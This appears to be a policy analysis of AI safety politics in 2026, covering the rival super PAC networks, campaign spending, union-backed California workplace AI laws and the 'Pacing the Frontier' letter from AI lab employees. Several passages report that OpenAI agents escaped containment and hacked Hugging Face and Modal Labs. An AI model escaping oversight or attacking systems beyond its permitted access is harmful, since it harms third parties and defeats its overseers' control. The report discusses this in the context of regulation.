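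Nobody outside Public First appears to have confirmed its $63 million figure, which may include grants to other groups, such as $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills and was running for Congress. The pro-safety network probably outspent its main opponent, but these doubts make that uncertain. Both spent far less than Elon Musk (more than $445 million) and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake ($166 million).

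### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These win rates, about 85 and 59 percent, are weak evidence of which network was more effective.

A fair test of a group's election spending would compare its candidates' results with each candidate's chances before the money arrived. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance can expect 42 wins, a rate of almost 88 percent, even if its money changes no votes. Ten wins out of 17 would be impressive if forecasters had given the average candidate a 40 percent chance, which implies about seven wins, but disappointing if they had given 80 percent, which implies about 14.

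Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. White argues that super PACs give small sums to near-certain winners partly to raise their own win rates and partly to buy or reward loyalty. Loyalty from safe incumbents can be useful to a group that wants to block bills, because they will almost certainly be in office to vote on them.

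But it is hard to secure a politician's support in advance with campaign money. Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models.

White's own count covers competitive races, where win rates are more informative. In the 12 that news organisations had called by the morning after the election, the side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs supported lost nine. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners, but more than $64 million of the spending on losers was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio Senate race. In the other 11 races, they spent more on the winners than on the losers. White's total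 also combines AI groups that disagree about regulation.

### Alex Bores and the South Carolina Senate race

Both networks spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan than on any other race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

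Bores lost despite a spending advantage, but one primary cannot show how much the money mattered. He might have lost by more without Public First, or won if neither side had spent anything. Leading the Future may not have cared much about who held the seat. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, which attacks a few candidates partly to frighten the others. A legislator who expects $8 million of hostile advertising after sponsoring a safety bill may decide not to sponsor one.

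Public First's $15 million weakened that threat, because a legislator could now expect help as well as attacks. The campaign against Bores also brought new opponents into politics. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he did not want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to silence candidates. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in lobbying, where one side's mobilisation draws in the other. The seat went to Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

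In South Carolina, AI groups spent about $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She won her primary runoff but lost in November to Annie Andrews, who will be the state's first Democratic senator in more than two decades. Graham's defeat was one of the biggest surprises of the year and could be read as a rejection of AI money.

Graham lost despite the $4.1 million, but there is no good evidence that the money caused her defeat. Democrats also took a Senate seat in Kansas, another state where Republicans usually win easily, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 on that race. Trump had also picked Graham himself, in a year when his party lost almost everywhere.

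### Patrons and the free-rider problem

Public First's $63 million comes to about 23 cents for each American adult. Olson's theory explains why those adults would never have raised it themselves, since no one person's 23 cents makes a noticeable difference. In 1983 the political scientist Jack Walker described a way around this problem. He surveyed several hundred associations active in Washington and found that most citizens' groups had started with money from outside their membership, from foundations, wealthy individuals, governments or other organisations. He called these funders patrons, and a group that has them doesn't need to collect from millions of people.

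Walker argues that the number of groups that speak for the public depends less on how many people share a concern than on whether a patron backs it. AI safety fits this account well. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, had funded safety groups for years before most voters took an interest. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded a super PAC that spent $977,000 to support Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law, in his primary for a House seat. Individual AI researchers also gave money.

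Anthropic is a less typical donor because the rules would apply to it. It gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and according to Reuters its gifts had reached at least $40 million by October. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections. The donations may still support campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for research, staff and lobbying, other donors' money can go to elections. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also personally gave $1 million.

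Anthropic's support for safety rules gives the public a lobby that can match its opponents and understands the technology. Other companies also find it harder to call a rule ruinous when one of their largest competitors is asking for it. Motor insurers gave drivers a similar advantage in the fight over air bags, but they stood to save money from the rule, while many of the rules Anthropic supports would cost it money.

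The main risk is that the patron chooses what the movement asks for. Anthropic supports audits and limits on the pace of development, but Amodei considers a full pause both impossible and undesirable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar insisting on a ban after Amodei published his plan. If a ban were in the public interest, a movement that depended on Anthropic would be slow to ask for it. The consumer groups that telephone companies recruited against an excise tax were in a similar position.

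Donors can also withdraw their support. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. Public First could lose funding just as quickly. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its new shareholders may not want it to fund campaigns for rules that reduce its profits.

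Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the terms at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The two networks wanted different laws, and the public agreed with one side much more than the other, so Campaign Legal Center goes too far in treating them as parts of one influence operation that drowns out ordinary voters. But donors from one industry did pay for most of the campaigning on both sides, and people with other concerns about AI, including unions, had far less to spend.

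### What else could explain the results

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. This national swing explains more of the results than anything the AI networks did. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Rutinel beat a Republican incumbent with Public First's help, but many other Democrats did the same without it. In Alabama, the network spent $960,000 on a Republican in his primary, but he lost to a Democrat in November even though legislators had redrawn the district to favour Republicans.

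AI nevertheless mattered to many voters. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Voters in 43 cities restricted data centres. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats in several important races. Exit polls cannot show how many votes the issue changed, because voters who disliked data centres may already have preferred the Democrat.

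Data centres are also a different issue from catastrophic risk. People who oppose a data centre near their home mostly worry about the environment and their quality of life, and outside audits of frontier models would address neither. A legislator could satisfy these voters with a law on electricity prices, without regulating AI developers.

In the summer's most alarming event, which did concern catastrophic risk, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the bills that followed, including one whose sponsors cited the attack as their reason for proposing standards to track and control agents. The incident may have made AI hard for Congress to ignore, as the Farmington explosion did with mine safety.

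The timing of the attack on Hugging Face limits how much it can explain. By then, Bores had lost, all three states had passed their laws, and Trahan had agreed to work with Obernolte. Congress passed the coal act 13 months after the Farmington mine disaster, and far less time has gone by since the attack. But the miners also had a specific demand and went on strike for it, while the AI bills range from technical standards to a ban on superintelligence.

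Donor withdrawals help to explain why Leading the Future spent far less than the $140 million it had said donors had committed. The same public alarm partly caused those withdrawals, so they are not a separate cause. The elections did not really test Hashim and Irwin's conclusion that no amount of money could have overcome voters' wish for regulation, because Leading the Future never spent most of what it had promised and put little money into close races. They better support a narrower claim by Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, who told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than AI money. Culpepper's work on salience would predict this.

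### Calls for regulation and a voluntary accord

Stigler expected industries to seek favours from the state, and Peltzman found that they usually resisted rules meant to protect the public. In September 2026, several AI leaders asked for rules that would slow their own companies. Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for government oversight and slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general idea.

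The White House and Congress did not take up the offer. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said legislation could not be rushed. The House had only one week left in session before the elections. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) treats the response as a test of whether the federal government was willing to act at all.

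Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed an accord with Trump on September 29. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord leaves open later regulation. According to Reuters, the companies also agreed to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

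The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise will not owe a fine. Companies can also do less than they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that they have given less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The AI leaders tried again on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and limits on the overall pace of development. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help create the next one, and the government could block a dangerous model. He wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he opposed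 weakening developers' liability. The same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers could absorb fixed costs that start-ups could not. The objection depends on which companies a law would cover. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, which would exclude almost every start-up. Amodei's plan could burden smaller companies if Congress set lower thresholds.

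Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". That is very little time for Congress, and most of it fell during an election campaign. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the Democratic victories have made a safety law more likely. The first binding result may be tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which lawmakers were trying to add to the defence bill in early December. The controls would restrict sales to China but not how American companies develop their models.

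In the Congress that meets in January 2027, neither party can pass a law on its own. Republicans who want pre-emption will need 16 Democratic senators to reach 60 votes, up from seven in 2025. Democrats who want a catastrophic-safety rule will need four Republican senators and then Trump's signature. To override his veto if every member voted, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

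## What unions and AI company employees have asked for

On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed five union-sponsored bills on AI at work, none of which concerned catastrophic risks. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help make a slowdown in AI development possible, but had not asked for any protection for their own jobs.

Unions already have the staff, dues and members that most diffuse interests lack, so they could be valuable allies for supporters of catastrophic-safety rules. But they would have to want those rules enough to spend money and influence that their members also need for other things.

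### Union members and lobbying budgets

American unions had 14.7 million members in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That was 10 percent of employees, half the share in 1983. About half the members worked for the government, where 32.9 percent of employees belonged to a union, compared with 5.9 percent in the private sector.

Union membership is especially low in some of the office work that AI could transform. Only 0.8 percent of employees in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services belong to a union, so a junior analyst who fears for her job probably has no union to ask for help. Membership is much higher in education, training and library occupations, at 32.5 percent.

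The AFL-CIO reported $3.4 million of federal lobbying over four filings, the latest in January 2026, according to the tracking site Congress.wiki. The US Chamber of Commerce spent $71.2 million in 2025, about 21 times as much and more than any other organisation, according to Legis1, another tracking site. Bloomberg Government puts total federal lobbying spending that year at about $5.3 billion.

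Individual unions also lobby. AFSCME, which represents public employees, spends about $750,000 a quarter, and the construction labourers' union LIUNA spent $280,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At those rates, the two unions and the AFL-CIO would together spend about $7.5 million a year, roughly a tenth of the Chamber's total. These figures cover lobbying on every subject, but leave out election work and members' calls to legislators, where unions are stronger.

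Much of the unions' lobbying in 2025 was defensive. The AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025) describes a campaign in Congress to support federal workers, which unions met weekly to coordinate. AFSCME fought the loss of bargaining rights, and LIUNA defended wage standards on government building projects. Olson's account of by-product lobbies would predict these priorities.

### What unions want from AI rules

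The AFL-CIO surveyed 1,200 workers about AI. Hsu reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that 95 percent wanted people to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Majorities this large are easier to get when respondents don't have to weigh a cost, and the reported questions did not mention one, such as slower hiring. Builders' groups had used such costs to turn Washington State's voters against an ergonomics rule.

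California's unions have won laws that meet similar demands. The table sorts some of the measures Newsom signed in September 2026, as the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes them.

| Demand | Bill | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | SB 951 | Employers must tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI |
| Human decisions on dismissal | SB 947 | Employers may not use AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and supporting data |
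| Limits on monitoring | AB 1331 | No AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| Limits on monitoring | AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems |
| Job protection | SB 928 | California State University may not replace its faculty with AI |
| Job protection | AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people |
| Job protection | AB 1979 | Licensed health professionals, not AI, must make clinical decisions |

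Another law, sponsored by the communications workers' union, requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. It helps customers and preserves jobs for the union's members.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on dismissals, SB 7, in October 2025. The bill would have required employers to notify staff and job applicants in writing when using AI for employment decisions, and barred employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to The National Law Review. It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). HR Dive reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools, and said the bill did not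 directly address misuse.

The same senator, Jerry McNerney, wrote SB 947. The federation's summary of the new law mentions discipline and dismissal but no general duty to give notice, so McNerney may have removed what Newsom disliked most. Senator Wiener had similarly won Newsom's signature for a frontier AI bill by asking for less after a veto. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said the 2026 bills had passed despite a massive corporate lobbying campaign worth millions of dollars, though the federation's announcement doesn't break down the spending. If she is right, the unions beat a richer opponent, but some of the laws, such as the ban on AI cameras in bathrooms, require little of employers.

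The unions acted without waiting for large job losses. Michael Bernick, a former head of California's employment department, told CBS News that the state's data showed no significant overall effect of AI on employment (*California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*). But union members already had complaints about AI. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a hospital, said software kept telling her that she lacked empathy and should change how she sounded. AB 1883 targets this kind of surveillance.

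Unions can also bargain with employers. Hsu reports that nurses have persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over software that sets staffing levels, although they have not stopped hospitals from using it. A hospital can agree to let nurses overrule an algorithm, but it has no power to make OpenAI test whether a model can help build weapons. To address catastrophic risks, a nurses' union would have to seek a law, lobbying against companies it does not bargain with.

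Some unions supported California's SB 1047 and SB 53, which is good evidence that unions do not oppose rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes. But they have put much more effort into rules on AI in the workplace, as European unions have.

### The split over data centres

In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction until the federal government established safeguards. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among the bill's supporters. The building trades oppose any such moratorium. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its 900,000 members to contact their elected officials and gave them suggested wording for social media posts.

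Electricians have a direct reason to object to a moratorium. Suppose it cost an electrician with no shares 3 percent of lifetime earnings and lowered the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy 40 percent of everyone's wealth. The electrician would gain only if the risk fell by more than 7.5 percentage points, because 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.03. An audit law that lowered the same risk without affecting construction would benefit the electrician however small the reduction. The union can therefore oppose a moratorium without opposing AI safety.

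The two sides also disagree about how long the work will last. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, argues that short-term construction jobs are a poor exchange for the many long-term jobs AI may destroy. Don Slaiman of the IBEW told Hsu that the union has contracts that run years into the future and that members will keep upgrading the equipment. Both could be right, because most of the people who build data centres do not hold the jobs AI threatens. For example, software running on equipment that an electrician installed might take over some of a nurse's work.

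In June 2026, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions joined Sam Altman and Michigan's Democratic governor at the groundbreaking for an OpenAI and Oracle data centre that many residents opposed. This fits Mildenberger's idea of double representation, in which an industry and its workers can press politicians of both parties for the same projects.

The AFL-CIO has to represent nurses as well as electricians. Shuler said in June that AI needed guardrails but that a moratorium was not the way to get them. Rules on dismissal and monitoring suit such a federation because they protect some members without taking work from others.

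Support for the moratorium is also weak evidence that unions want rules to prevent AI catastrophes. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, called data centres a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. Those would be reasons to slow construction even if advanced AI were perfectly controllable.

AI companies have paid for union training. In 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a training centre in New York, funded with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said teachers needed to learn to use AI and set limits on it. Lois Weiner, a writer and teachers' union activist, told Truthout that leaders had made such decisions without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, an officer of an AFT local in California, thought the national union had since done too much to help teachers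 adapt and too little to organise them.

After the national AFT announced company funding for training, its California affiliate sponsored AB 2148, which prevents public schools from replacing staff with AI. The funding has therefore not stopped the teachers from seeking workplace rules, though a union that relies on companies for training may hesitate to criticise them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

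Employees of frontier developers are far fewer than the AFT's members and have a larger stake in how companies build AI. On July 28, 2026, they published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

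The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's help.

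They turned to the government because of a problem much like free riding. Suppose two developers each expect $10 billion in profit. If both slow down, each gives up $1 billion and the risk of disaster falls sharply. If only one does, it loses $5 billion, mostly to its rival, and the risk hardly changes. Both might accept a joint slowdown that neither would start alone. Each would also need a way to check that the other had slowed down, which is one of the tools the letter's supporters want.

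In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a breakdown from that evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
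| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These small shares understate support among the people who build the models, because the staff numbers also include employees such as lawyers and salespeople. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later guessed that nearly 1,400 signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. Her guess implies 14,000 to 17,000 employees, while LinkedIn lists more than 26,000 for these three companies alone.

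Executives as well as employees signed the letter, so it was not simply a case of workers confronting their employers. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive. The anonymous signatures suggest that some employees still saw a risk in adding their names. Because executives and staff signed together, the letter is not evidence of who persuaded whom before several AI leaders called for slower development in September.

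Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers were as divided over whether it would collapse as experts are over the danger of AI. In thezvi's view, the cautious wording let people with different estimates of the risk sign. A stronger text might have attracted fewer of the senior signatories who made legislators take notice. On August 4, Representative Josh Gottheimer supported the letter and went further by calling for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

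TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist pressure from the military to loosen limits on its use of their AI.

### Brockman's second donation

OpenAI's staff had already put pressure on one of their own executives, Greg Brockman, over a donation to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favours light regulation. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million in two equal parts. The second part was due in the first quarter of 2026 but did not arrive in that quarter or the next (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

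*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a blog post about the matter. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days after publication, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the "distraction" the super PAC had become for them. He and his wife had no plans to give more.

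In July, seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter rules for frontier developers, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That averages about $31,000 each, far more than most workers could afford. The $25 million Brockman withheld was still more than 100 times their combined donations. If staff pressure caused his decision, these employees' objections affected the elections much more than their donations could.

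Several people have claimed credit for the reversal. Guardrails Alliance attributed it to pressure from inside and outside the company. Representative Greg Casar said that progressives had worked to make Leading the Future toxic, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Brockman mentioned the effect on his colleagues in his message, which supports the view that employees mattered, but an executive writing to employees would naturally emphasise them. The payment was also already late by June. Brockman announced his decision that month, so the July donations cannot explain it, though staff had been complaining before then.

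### What employees know and what they could lose

Frontier developers depend on a few thousand researchers with rare skills, who work together and can discuss a problem on the company's messaging system within minutes. Like the coal miners of 1969, these researchers can organise easily, although they have not gone on strike. They also know things that legislators and most union members do not, such as how models behave before release.

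Unlike the miners, many AI company employees own part of the business. Reuters points out that federal rules could cut the industry's profits by slowing releases or forcing changes to products. Under the rule in the earlier example, which lowers the value of AI companies by 10 percent, an employee with 60 percent of her wealth in her employer's shares would lose 6 percent of her wealth. If the catastrophe destroyed 40 percent of everyone's wealth, she would gain only if the rule reduced its probability by more than 15 percentage points.

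Employees who expect a worse outcome would benefit from a rule that reduced its probability by a smaller amount. Mikita Balesni, while a researcher at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Extinction would destroy everything, so a rule that reduced its probability by more than six percentage points would benefit even this heavily invested employee. A less worried colleague with the same shares might reasonably oppose the rule. The letter avoided this conflict because it asked for preparations, which cost shareholders very little.

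Later in 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The three had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand, but OpenAI said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers replied that they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

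Public evidence does not show who is right, and a company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets worth billions of dollars. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi expects the firings to discourage others from speaking, whoever is right. Whistleblower protection is therefore the rule that most directly helps employees warn the public. But a law that protects reports to officials might not protect a researcher who shares confidential designs with an outside expert.

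### Occupation, perceived risk and party politics

Demands from unions and open letters reflect the views of organised workers, which may differ from those of workers in general. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, used a survey experiment to test whether people support regulation when AI threatens their own kind of work. Some participants read about technology's effects on routine jobs, some read about its effects on white-collar jobs, and a comparison group read neither. The researchers expected reading about either to increase support for regulation, especially among people with that type of job.

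On average, the news made only a modest difference, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected direction. This may help explain why AI researchers mobilised before most office workers did, although the experiment measured attitudes and not whether anyone would join a campaign.

A larger survey found no clear link between occupation and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support was higher among people who considered AI a high risk and among older, richer and better-educated people. They suggest that worry about losing jobs is widespread across occupations. Broad occupational categories could also hide differences, since translators and surgeons are both professionals but face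 very different prospects.

The researchers also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals with randomly varied features, to isolate the effect of each feature. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to win, roughly 56 percent against 44. This gap was about four times as large as the preference for government over company control or for international over national rules. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results don't measure support for audits of frontier models. For AI in workplaces, people had no clear preference between government rules and company self-regulation.

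These results suggest that many people want some regulation, but their jobs alone do not determine which kind. Legislators therefore have considerable freedom to interpret what workers want. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how legislators used this freedom in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. An AI model identified speeches about AI and work and classified the responses politicians proposed.

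| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for workers who lose out | 2.3% |

Even in 2026, less than 1 percent of speeches concerned AI and work. Radical left parties supported restriction most clearly. Social democrats, the traditional allies of many unions, saw threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned towards promoting AI. Earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right, yet those parties, like the mainstream right, mostly promoted adoption. A worker who wants restrictions may therefore have no large party that offers them. But speeches are an imperfect guide to laws, and parties may change position once more people lose their jobs.

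### Which rules each group gains from

The table compares workers' interests at work. Everyone would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, whether or not they lobbied for it.

| Group | Gains most from | Has little special stake in | Opposes or would lose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, teachers and call-centre staff | Human decisions and limits on monitoring and replacement | Audits and incident reports for frontier models | Federal laws that override state workplace rules |
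| Electricians and building workers | Wage standards and steady construction | Audits and incident reports for frontier models | Data centre moratoriums |
| Office workers without a union | Notice of layoffs and limits on replacement | Audits and incident reports for frontier models | Rules that discourage hiring |
| AI company employees | Whistleblower protection and limits that bind every developer | Monitoring rules in other industries | Limits on their employer alone, or a permanent ban |

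The office workers have much the same interests as the nurses but are far less organised, so laws that protect them often depend on unions they do not belong to. SB 947, for example, may help a non-union analyst whose employer would otherwise let software dismiss her.

### Whether job fears can build support for catastrophic-safety rules

Campaigners could try to connect these interests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. They think campaigns on everyday harms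 would make AI a more important issue for voters and create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks.

Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, and they ran the test before OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July 2026. News of the attacks may have made the danger seem less abstract. Their argument also depends on people who are worried about their jobs coming to support audits or limits on dangerous models, which a message test does not cover. A politician could offer those people retraining instead.

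The parliamentary speeches suggest that politicians usually offer something else. California's unions likewise used public concern about AI in 2026 to win laws on dismissal and surveillance. But California had passed SB 53 the year before with union support, so workplace rules do not always displace catastrophic-safety rules. The best evidence for displacement would be a legislature dropping a safety bill to make room for a workplace bill, and California's record contains no such case.

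Fear of losing jobs to AI is more likely to build support for some catastrophic-safety rules than for others. A limit on the pace of development that delayed a translator's replacement by a year would save her a year's pay, whereas an audit that left the release date unchanged would not protect her job. Workers who fear replacement therefore have a personal reason to support limits on pace, but these are also the rules most likely to reduce electricians' work and AI employees' wealth.

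Legislators can instead put both kinds of protection in one bill, as SB 53 did on a small scale by protecting whistleblowers. A broader bill would give more unions a reason to lobby for it, but it would also draw opposition from employers in every industry. Quarries and cat-litter mines likewise opposed the silica rule when regulators extended it beyond coal.
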